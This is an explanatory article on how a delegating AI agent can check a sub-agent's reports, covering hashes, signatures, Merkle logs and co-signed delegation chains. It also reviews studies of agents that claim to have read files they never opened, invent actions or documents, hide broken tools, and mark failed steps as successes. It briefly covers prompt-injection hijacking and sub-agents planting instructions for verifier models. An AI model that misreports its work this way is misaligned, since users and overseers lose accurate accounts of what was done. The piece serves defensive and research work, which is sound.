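# Verifying that a sub-agent did the work it was assigned: signatures, execution logs, output schemas and repeated analysis

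## What there is to verify when an agent delegates work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and chooses each step based on the last result. Many agents now delegate parts of their work to other agents, so that several jobs can run at once and the first agent does not have to keep track of every detail. The first agent then receives a report about work it did not observe. Verifying delegated work means using evidence other than the report to determine whether to believe it.

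The *delegator* is the agent or program that assigns the task and must decide whether to believe the report. Product manuals often call it an orchestrator. The *sub-agent* receives the task and sends back a report or a result. The *runtime* is the ordinary software that executes a language model's tool calls and passes the results back, since the model cannot open a file by itself. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result.

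### From prompt to report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical arrangement in the documentation for its agent software. The delegator writes a prompt, which is normally all the sub-agent receives from the delegator's conversation. The sub-agent starts with a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it), repeatedly calls tools and reads the results, and then writes a final message. The delegator receives only that message and may condense it further in its answer to the user.

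A sub-agent's context is deliberately isolated so that it can go through dozens of files without filling up the delegator's context, which is a large part of the reason to delegate. The runtime keeps the sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, so there is evidence to check the report against. But a delegator that reads the whole transcript does much of the reading it meant to avoid, so useful verification has to take much less effort than the work itself.

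The delegator gets a few facts from the runtime rather than from the sub-agent. For example, Anthropic's runtime marks a sub-agent's output as partial if the sub-agent reaches its turn limit. This mark is an attested record, meaning that its content comes from a party other than the agent it describes. It covers only one cause of unfinished work, so the runtime does not mark the output of a sub-agent that stops on its own after a dozen files and reports that it has finished.

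Designers of research agents have faced the same problem. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long web research, the main agent cannot observe a sub-agent's intermediate steps, so the sub-agent's report must cite a web address for every important conclusion. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) adds a verifier that sends failed reports back for more research or revision, so the delegator sees only reports that pass. Citations work well for claims about the world, because the delegator can check the source, but they help much less with claims about the sub-agent's own conduct, such as "I read all of it".

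### Six questions in one

For example, a delegator asks a sub-agent to review 40 source files for defects and run the project's test suite. Some minutes later, the sub-agent returns one line: "all 40 files reviewed, tests pass, two defects found".

Checking whether a sub-agent did its work involves six questions. The first is who sent the report, since it could have come from some other program or been changed on the way. The second is whether the reported actions happened, and in particular whether anything ran the test suite. The third is whether the sub-agent read all 40 files or only 31, and whether it read each one in full or only the first fifty lines. The fourth is which model did the review, which matters if the delegator is paying another company for a strong and expensive one. The fifth is whether the result is right, since the two reported defects could be false alarms and the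 sub-agent could have missed a worse one in file 17. The sixth is whether the report is still true. If a colleague edits file 17 after the test run, the passing result applies only to the earlier version of the code.

A verifier who has answered one of these questions still knows little about the others. A sub-agent can open every file, run every test, use the promised model, and still miss the defect that matters. It can also write "tests pass" without running them and happen to be correct.

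### Eight ways for the report to mislead

Turned round, the questions give a list of things that can go wrong.

1. Altered or impersonated output: someone changes the report on its way to the delegator, or sends a report in the sub-agent's name.
2. Invented actions: the sub-agent reports a step that never took place, such as a test run.
3. Partial work reported as complete: the sub-agent reads 25 files and reports 40.
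4. A cheaper model or method substituted: the provider runs a smaller model than the one it sold, or the sub-agent searches for keywords where the task called for reading.
5. Honest work with a wrong result: the sub-agent carries out every step and still misses a defect, or reports one that is not there.
6. A hijacked sub-agent: a comment planted in one of the files contains instructions, and the sub-agent follows those instead of the delegator's.
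7. Stale or resent evidence: a true record no longer applies because the code has changed since, or someone sends yesterday's record again as today's (a replay attack).
8. A dishonest or compromised signer: the party whose signature everyone relies on signs false records, or an attacker has its key.

An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, whether the agent invented an action or did only part of the work it reported. Overclaims are common enough in current models that a 2026 study, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, is devoted to them.

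Security researchers have concentrated on malice instead. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested what one malicious agent can do when agents pass a task from one to the next with no one coordinating them. Some attacks made every task fail. They count an agent as malicious even if it behaved well until a planted instruction took it over. A sub-agent can overclaim without any attacker, so overclaiming is the more ordinary worry for developers who run all their sub-agents on their own machine.

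A sub-agent can also try to hijack the AI model that checks its work by planting instructions in its output, a threat listed in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). Anthropic's runtime scans a sub-agent's final message for imitations of the runtime's own control tags and neutralizes them before the delegator reads the message. It never rewords or removes any of the text, so an ordinary persuasive falsehood still reaches the delegator.

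### The cryptography, with small examples

Several of these threats have partial answers in standard cryptography. Five constructions do nearly all the work.

A *hash function* turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, a small change gives an unrelated one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a value beginning 2cf24dba in hexadecimal for "hello" and one beginning 185f8db3 for "Hello". A delegator that records the hash of each of the 40 files before it hands over the task can later check whether a record refers to exactly those versions. Hashes are poor evidence that a sub-agent read the files, because one shell command can hash all 40 without a model reading any of them.

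A *digital signature* ties bytes to the holder of a key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the specification for US federal agencies, the signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer's software typically hashes the message and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. NIST's overview *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since.

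Suppose the sub-agent's operator signs the line about the 40 files, and someone changes "two defects" to "no defects" in transit. Verification fails, and the delegator knows to discard the message. But if the sub-agent opened only twelve files and the operator signs the same line, verification succeeds even though the line is false.

The scheme also depends on the private key staying secret and, over longer periods, on the underlying mathematics remaining hard to break. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms and to identify where they rely on digital signatures, as MeriTalk reported in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat to current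 cryptography. The possibility of a later quantum attack matters for a signed record that an auditor may want to rely on in ten years, but hardly for a code review that the delegator uses within the hour.

A *keyed hash* does a similar job between two parties that already share a secret. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, 1997) set out the standard construction, which mixes a secret key into the hash of a message to produce a tag. Suppose the runtime and the delegator share a key that the sub-agent never sees. The runtime writes "test suite finished, exit code 0" (zero usually means success) and attaches the tag for that line. The delegator recomputes the tag and compares the two. A sub-agent that made up the line could not supply the right tag. Unlike a digital signature, though, the tag can't be used to convince anyone else, because the delegator has the same key and could have made the tag itself.

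A *hash chain* protects the order and content of a series of records. Each entry's hash covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash("opened parser.py")
h2 = hash(h1 + "opened lexer.py")
h3 = hash(h2 + "ran test suite: exit code 0")
```

If someone later changes the first entry to "opened config.py", h1 changes, and h2 and h3 no longer fit. This check helps against an attack Laws and colleagues describe, in which an agent modifies, drops or inserts entries in the list of completed work before passing it on. But anyone who controls the whole file can make the change and recompute every later hash, so that the file looks intact. The chain therefore protects only the entries that came before the last hash someone else has recorded.

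A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, and so on up to a single value, the root. Its advantage is that one can prove an entry is in the log without sending the log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such logs for the certificates that identify websites, and work through a tree with seven entries. Number them 0 to 6, and suppose the delegator holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The log's operator sends three hashes: that of entry 2, the combined hash of entries 0 and 1, and the combined hash of entries 4 to 6. The delegator then computes:

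```
A    = hash(entry 3)
B    = hash(hash of entry 2, A)         covers entries 2-3
C    = hash(hash of entries 0-1, B)     covers entries 0-3
root = hash(C, hash of entries 4-6)     covers entries 0-6
```

If the last line equals the root that the delegator already has, entry 3 is in the log. The three hashes are the *inclusion proof*. The proof stays short as the log grows. With 41 entries, one for each file and one for the test run, it needs at most six hashes, and with a million entries it needs at most twenty. A related *consistency proof* shows that the log under a later root still contains everything under an earlier one. This makes the record an *append-only log*, whose keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove one without detection.

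An inclusion proof shows only that a particular entry, such as the one for file 3, is present in the log. To discover that there is no entry for file 27, the delegator needs the complete list and some reason to think that the runtime logs every read. The log's operator can also misbehave by showing different versions to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. A trusted party here is one that must behave correctly for the proof to mean anything.

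### Evidence about events and evidence about the work

All of this is cryptographic evidence, which can show that certain bytes carry a certain key's signature or that one entry came before another. In a behavioural check, the delegator tests the work itself, for example by running the test suite again, opening file 17 to look for the defect, or comparing an answer with one it already knows.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for logging signed statements about software, that a signature may still verify after the information under it has proved unreliable. Their logs hold dishonest or compromised signers accountable but do not prevent them. Because accountability comes afterwards, it helps an auditor more than a delegator who is about to release the code.

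Laws and colleagues point out that existing schemes for authorising agents limit what an agent may do but do not establish whether it faithfully does what it was told. Their protocol produces a tamper-evident trace of each agent's actions, which can be verified cryptographically to detect agents that break the protocol. Because this check cannot detect an agent that follows the protocol but lies, they added a language model to analyse the meaning of the trace. Together, the two methods detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible, assuming malicious agents do not collude.

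Behavioural checks vary greatly in strength. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) first sorts them by who does the checking: the agent itself, a separate verifier, or a gate that blocks the work until it passes. The essay's more useful distinction is whether the check looks at the work in a different form. An agent that rereads its own code is likely to repeat its mistake, whereas running the code gives a result that the agent did not write. The coding agent Cursor similarly checks user interfaces by taking a screenshot of the running app and comparing it with the intended result.

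An agent can repeat a mistake even when the form changes, though Meiklejohn suggests this is impossible. If it misunderstands what a function is for, it can write both the function and its tests to the same misunderstanding, and the tests will pass. Changing the form is still a good rule of thumb, and the neglect of verification it is meant to address looks real. Meiklejohn cites a survey of seven multi-agent frameworks in which stopping too early and missing or faulty verification made up 23.5% of failures.

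In the running example, the delegator can rerun the test suite in a few minutes of computing time. Whether the sub-agent ran the tests earlier then hardly matters, because the delegator has a fresh result on the current code. The delegator can fully check the claim "all 40 files reviewed" only by reviewing the files again, so it relies much more on evidence of what the sub-agent opened and read.

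### Cutting tasks to fit the available checks

One response is to delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, all at Google DeepMind, proposed this in February 2026 as *contract-first decomposition*. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026) restates the principle as requiring whoever divides the work to decide in advance how to show that it is complete.

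Tomašev and colleagues recognise four ways to verify finished work. The delegator can inspect the outcome directly, pay a trusted third party to audit it, demand a cryptographic proof that a specified program ran correctly on a given input, or have several agents judge the outcome and reward those who side with the majority. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and obtains signed evidence. A then checks B's own work and confirms that B verified C's. Because A never deals with C directly, it has to trust B's ability to check, and every further link adds another agent whose checking must be trusted.

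They also found little support for any of this in the protocols that agents use. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, when a task is marked as completed, the delegator accepts it without further verification. The format has no standard place for a proof or a chain of signatures. They sketch a "verification policy" that would be attached to the task. Their sample policy requires a signed log of unit tests, validated by a named test-running service, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. A sub-agent that cannot produce this evidence must decline the task at the start.

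The idea fits mathematics best. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) is a system of agents that helps write machine-checked proofs about real-time software scheduling. Its primary agent breaks a difficult lemma into subgoals and gives each to a sub-agent. A mechanical check confirms that the original lemma follows from the subgoals taken together, so the split doesn't have to be taken on trust. When a sub-agent fails, the primary agent divides that subgoal further and keeps whatever the others have proved.

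Elsewhere the contracts are looser. The agent instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in office-like tasks, allow delegation only where the subtask takes more than one step and produces something that can be verified independently. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) attaches a contract to each task, with an objective, success criteria and a budget. In its example, the task is to summarise a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including revenue figures, using no more than 6,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). The sub-agent uses 8,200, and software on the delegator's side detects the breach. The contract makes auditing possible but is not meant to restrain an adversary. A program can easily count words and tokens, but checking whether the revenue figures are correct is work the delegator would have wanted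 to hand off.

The test suite is simple to handle, because the delegator can send it to a service that runs it and signs the log, but the method only partly works for the 40-file review. Splitting the review into 40 tasks of one file each makes coverage much easier to check, since a missing report is now visible. However, the delegator has to write 40 prompts, and the reviews miss defects that arise between files, as when one module sends metres and another expects feet. It is also no easier to verify that one file has no defects than to verify that all 40 have none. Even if the delegator splits the review into functions or single lines, nobody has a test that rules out unknown defects in any of the pieces.

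Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability among the characteristics of a task. For tasks that have little of it, such as open-ended research, they prescribe either sub-agents that have earned high trust or expensive human oversight. This is hard to reconcile with their binding rule against delegating work that nobody can verify. They also offer no implementation or experiment, so it is unknown how much ordinary work can meet the rule.

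## File reviews reported as complete when files were never opened

A real experiment tested agents on a task much like the 40-file review. In September 2026, researchers at Tara Research and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, published OverclaimBench, a benchmark that gives an agent between 100 and 519 files to review and then compares the agent's report with its transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report did not warn the user that files had been left unopened.

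### Counting the files an agent opened

Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involve text: checking 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. Each task ends in a one-page brief. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to say how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention a gap in its review has omitted something the user asked for.

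The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code for the Claude models, because developers use them that way. They also ran four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The largest scenario takes up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those models had room to read everything.

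A program decides which files the agent opened. It finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file, and counts the file as *touched* if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call and so entered the model's context. If every file begins with the same three-line copyright notice, an agent that prints only the notice from each file has touched none of them, but printing one more line from each is enough to touch them all if those lines are unique. A file name in a directory listing does not count. Reads by sub-agents count the same as reads by the main agent.

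The researchers deliberately set a low bar for counting a file as touched, so that an agent that searched or skimmed a file gets credit for it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every unique line.

When a run missed at least one file, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) sorted the report into one of three classes. In an *admission*, the agent tells the user that the review was partial. In an *omission*, it leaves out the gap without claiming full coverage. In an *explicit overclaim*, it says it read files in full when it never touched at least one of them. Omissions and explicit overclaims both count as *misleading*. The judge received the report and the program's list of touched and untouched files, so it did not have to search the transcript. It classified each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts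 agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which does not affect the 80.4%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but the task is fairly simple once a program has worked out the coverage.

### What the agents reported

Overall, 52.8% of incomplete reviews explicitly claimed full coverage and another 27.5% left the gap out. Only 19.6% admitted it. The models differed a good deal:

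| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete reviews that were misleading | Incomplete reviews that explicitly claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 82.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 75.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 96.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 90.2% | 34.1% |
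| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text tasks only) | 0.0% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 82.5% | 73.7% |

In the most extreme example the researchers give, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not show the model its text, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed full coverage falsely, but 65.9% of its incomplete reviews did not mention that they were incomplete. A delegator that checked only for false statements would have caught few of those.

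Claude Opus 5 is evidently able to describe partial work accurately, but often does not. In one release check, it reported that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample", when it had never opened 46 of them. In one proof review, by contrast, it reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it identified the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

A report that admits no gap is weak evidence that the agent opened every file. Besides the 152 runs that admitted a gap, there were 988 that did not, and the agent had touched every file in only 366 of those (37%). The wording of a report is also a poor guide to the size of the gap, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate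 of runs that touched every file.

### Why the benchmark needs no finding of intent

If an agent reports reviewing 40 files but the transcript contains text from only 31, the report is an overclaim under the OverclaimBench criterion, whether the agent lost count or set out to deceive, and whether or not the other nine files contain a defect. In each case, a delegator deciding whether to release the code has the same problem, because the agent didn't read nine of the files. The criterion can be applied without showing that the agent lied, which would take evidence of what it believed, and researchers disagree about what would count as such evidence for a language model. Nor does anyone have to repeat the review, as they would to show that its findings were wrong.

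However, the criterion covers only claims about actions that leave a trace, so it applies to "I read file 17" but not to "I checked the argument in file 17 carefully." In the proof scenario, some agents opened a faulty proof, restated the faulty step in corrected form and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. Their transcripts show that they opened the file, so a count of opened files would not flag them.

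### What happens when the agent must delegate

In the main experiment, each agent chose whether to use sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. To isolate the effect of delegation, the researchers ran three Claude and three GPT models another 1,200 times on the same scenarios. In half of these runs, they added an instruction to give substantial parts of the review to sub-agents and combine their findings. In the other half, they added an instruction to do everything alone.

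| | Sub-agents prohibited (600 runs) | Sub-agents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Explicit overclaims, as a share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

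Someone who takes every report at face value is misled less often with delegation, in 30.5% of runs instead of 46.0%, because more of the reviews are complete. But someone who relies on the agent to mention gaps does worse. With sub-agents required, between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews did not mention the gap. (The 83% is for Claude Opus 5, which had only six incomplete reviews.) The increase in undisclosed gaps came from the Claude models, whose rate rose from about 65% to 88%. The GPT models were already at about 95% without sub-agents.

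Part of the increase could be a selection effect. Delegation turned many partial reviews into complete ones, and those that stayed partial may have been the ones whose gaps were hard to notice.

The experiment also does not establish whether the false statement began with the main agent or a sub-agent. The program pools everything that the main agent and its sub-agents read, but the judge sees only the main agent's report. If a sub-agent skips nine files and returns "all files read", a main agent that repeats this will contradict the combined record, even though it may have nothing in its own context showing that the claim is false. A delegator would need a different remedy for this failure to check than for an agent misreporting its own work.

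Some evidence suggests that models repeat such claims. Before publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic published this criticism, called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyse multi-agent settings in future. The review shows that people inside the company had noticed the problem, but not how common it is.

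### Blocked tasks and unfinished transactions

OverclaimBench tasks are long but possible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what agents report when they cannot succeed. The study gave 11 models 200 tasks with something broken or missing, and recorded whether the agent said so. When the tool for reading files was broken, agents failed to report it in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the user asked for a document that did not exist online, agents wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45% of cases. The study counted an agent as honest if it labelled its file as a placeholder.

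Newer models have since replaced all 11, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Two follow-up tests on three of the models are more useful to a delegator because they concern how to phrase the task. Many of the tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which often leaves the agent no place to write "I could not open the file". When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by less for the other two. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal also helped, but 25% to 50% of failures still went unreported.

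Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the final state of the database. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. On a separate benchmark, coding agents that work with personal apps claimed success in 75.8% of the failures in which they stated an outcome.

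The figure was only 3% in a third customer-service setting, telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed such checks, it had just 15 false claims, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

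OverclaimBench warns against applying its rates to agent work in general. It has only five scenarios, and these were developed by testing drafts on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The tasks are deliberately demanding, with large nested folders and evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The files are kept private so that future models can't train on them, so anyone who wants to repeat the exact experiment needs the researchers' approval.

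Studies of real coding sessions give lower figures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce, reports severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions. A case counted as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences serious. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented the list to the user. In another, a supervising agent noticed that a sub-agent had failed, did the work itself and improperly marked the step as a success.

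In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. Inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up 22.58% of these, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions. The share was 26.66% in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections of all kinds became rarer per message, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

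These numbers are compatible with OverclaimBench, because most coding sessions are not reviews of several hundred files and both field studies miss the most common kind of failure in the benchmark. Transluce's headline figure leaves out milder cases, and the lab found omissions hard to detect because someone has to check the whole transcript for a missing action. Tang and colleagues count only problems that a developer noticed and complained about, and developers soon notice a broken button but hardly ever notice a skipped file. The two studies also draw partly on the same public collection of sessions, so they are not fully independent.

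An operator whose agent delegates work might worry about who catches the errors. Among the objections that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% of cases and needed the developer to push back in 91.49%. When the delegator is itself an agent, there may be no one to push back.

### Why models overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers two explanations, and in both, the training reward does not depend on whether the report is true.

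The first is *specification gaming*, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure its trainers use instead of the goal they had in mind. A grader that sees only the final message may well score "I read all 240 proofs" higher than "I read 74 of them". Training would then discourage the model from admitting what it skipped. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims its earlier model o3 made about its own actions, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

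The second is *goal misgeneralisation*. Perhaps the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then reward doing the work and claiming to have done it equally. A model that had learned only to make the claim would look faultless in training, and would start reporting work it hadn't done when a task became so long and tedious that the work took much more effort than the claim.

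The researchers did not test either explanation. Letting graders see the transcript should help if the first is right. If the second is right, it would change little on its own, because the training tasks would contain no false reports to penalise. Trainers would then also need tasks on which models are likely to stop early.

Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. After o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three versions of GPT-5.6, which came later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the earlier GPT-5 never hid that a requested document did not exist, but it failed to report a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. Models seem to learn honesty about the particular kind of failure they trained on, and a long review that the agent could have finished is different from an impossible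 task. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, so the rates may fall, but a delegator still has to decide whether to accept each report.

### What the delegator can get from the transcript

For the 40-file review, a delegator can use OverclaimBench's counting method almost unchanged. Before handing over the task, the delegator runs a short program that finds the unique lines in each file. Afterwards, the program searches the sub-agent's tool results for those lines and lists the files without a match. The delegator can then send those files, perhaps nine of them, back for review. The same program can report what share of each file's lines the sub-agent saw, which shows when a sub-agent read only the first fifty lines.

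Asking another language model to judge from the whole transcript whether the work was done is a much weaker check, at least on the evidence from 2026. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts on the customer-service runs, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, even when that message was the false claim. A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. If staff could inspect only a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. The judges were fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the same line of work. Counting unique lines needs neither a judge nor examples, but it works only for claims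 about reading known files.

All of this assumes that the transcript is an attested record that the sub-agent cannot alter. That is reasonable when the delegator's operator runs everything and keeps the records out of the sub-agent's reach, though agents have already been caught faking tool calls in their transcripts. It is much less reasonable when the sub-agent belongs to another company, because the delegator then gets the transcript, if at all, from the same party that sent the report.

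## Signed outputs and co-signed delegation records

When the sub-agent belongs to another company, the delegator can't count on an honest transcript, but it can insist on a digitally signed report that the company can't later disown. If the company passed part of the work to a third party, the delegator may also want proof of who delegated what to whom.

A two-layer design from August 2026 provides signed outputs and co-signed delegation records for agents run by separate *deployers*, the companies or people who operate them. It is meant to help investigators establish, after an incident, which deployer released a harmful output and whether anyone had authorised that deployer to take part.

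### Signing what the runtime releases

In the first layer, the deployer's runtime does the signing, and the language model never handles the key. When the model has finished, the runtime hashes the exact text it is about to release, puts the hash in a short record and signs the record. In simplified form, the record for the 40-file review would look like this:

```
issuer:     review firm, key 7
output:     hash("all 40 files reviewed, tests pass, two defects found")
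expires:    18:00 today
nonce:      83f1c2
signature:  made with the review firm's private key over the lines above
```

The *nonce* is a number that the issuer uses only once. On receiving the report and the record, the verifier checks that:

1. the signature is valid for the issuer's public key;
2. the key is one that the verifier has on file for this issuer;
3. the record has not expired;
4. the hash of the received text equals the hash in the record;
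5. the verifier has not seen the nonce before.

A report that someone altered in transit fails the fourth check. A resent record fails the fifth, but only at a verifier that has already seen it. Another company that receives the record for the first time has no reason to reject it, and the design leaves that problem unsolved.

A model hijacked by a planted instruction cannot reveal the signing key, because only the runtime has it. But the runtime will still sign the hijacked model's output. The design also assumes that the runtime can be trusted.

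### Recording who delegated to whom

Suppose a payments company delegates the review to a review firm, which passes the database files to a specialist. If each of the three signs only its own record, someone can remove the review firm's record and the other two signatures will still verify. Each record therefore needs a signed reference to the record before it, its *parent*. It also includes the number of records that should precede it, so that a verifier notices if the chain is too short.

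The designers compared three ways to build the reference. In a *signed linked list*, the child (the deployer that received the task) puts the hash of the parent's record in its own record and signs the result. The *Merkle-chain variant* replaces that hash with a Merkle commitment, which could let someone prove part of a chain without showing the rest, but again only the child signs. In the *co-signed graph*, both deployers sign the same statement:

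```
linked list:      child signs    (child's record, hash of parent's record)

co-signed graph:  T = (protocol label, hash of parent's record, child's record)
                  parent signs   T
                  child signs    T
```

The difference matters if a thief steals the review firm's private key. Suppose the thief writes a false review of some software and wants to make it look as though the payments company commissioned it. With the linked list, the thief hashes a genuine record from the payments company, puts the hash in the false record and signs it with the stolen key. The verifier accepts the false record because the signature is valid and the hash matches a real record. The thief needs nothing secret from the payments company. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the thief can compute the commitment from public information too.

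With the co-signed graph, the verifier also requires the payments company's signature on T, which the thief cannot make. The thief also cannot reuse an old signature, because T contains every field of the child's record, including the output hash, the expiry time and the nonce. The protocol label prevents the thief from using a signature the company made for another purpose. The designers prove that the attack always works against the other two constructions, but that against the co-signed graph it requires forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash.

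| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Claim a parent that never delegated the task | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's | Change the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Either one | Rewrite a run of later records within the same company | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | Invent a delegation between the two companies | Accepted | Accepted |

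With both keys, the thief can produce everything the verifier asks for. Two dishonest companies acting together can do the same without any theft.

Co-signing requires the parent's signing service to be online whenever a child needs its signature. If the service rejects the request or takes too long, the delegation fails. The parent's signature means only that the parent authorised the child to take part, but it may be mistaken for approval of the review because it covers the hash of the child's output.

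### What the tests covered and what the evidence costs

The designers tested their verifiers on 27,000 malformed records and chains, and the verifiers accepted none. This shows that the software performs its checks correctly on a fixed list of attacks, but the designers acknowledge that it doesn't measure how hard the design is to break.

They then ran the whole process with a real language model. A parent agent found a child agent through Google's A2A protocol. The child called a tool, a small model on the same laptop wrote the text, and the child's signer obtained the parent's co-signature before returning the text. All 30 tasks passed verification. The verifier also rejected a false claim that was made with only the child's key and that the linked list had accepted.

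Tasks with co-signed evidence took 813.1 milliseconds on average, 5.5% more than the 770.8 milliseconds without any evidence. This comparison is noisy, however. Tasks with the linked list took even longer, at 826.2 milliseconds, although the list involves less cryptography. The separately timed steps are a better guide to the added time. The child's signer took 11.6 milliseconds to issue a record, including the wait for the parent, and full verification took 16.7 milliseconds. The model took 681.3 milliseconds to write its text.

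In another test, the parent's signer, the child's signer and the program coordinating them ran on separate machines in three zones of Amazon's cloud. All 1,000 delegation paths passed verification. Issuing the evidence took an average of 3.7 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.0. The system also rejected a resent record, a parent it had no key for and a revoked child key.

The cloud timings leave out encrypted connections, the model's own running time and the key-management services in which companies usually keep their signing keys. No independent companies took part in the live test, and neither test covers the public internet. Even if the true delay were ten times longer, it would hardly matter in a review that takes several minutes, so delay is a poor reason not to sign.

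### Authority that an intermediary can rewrite

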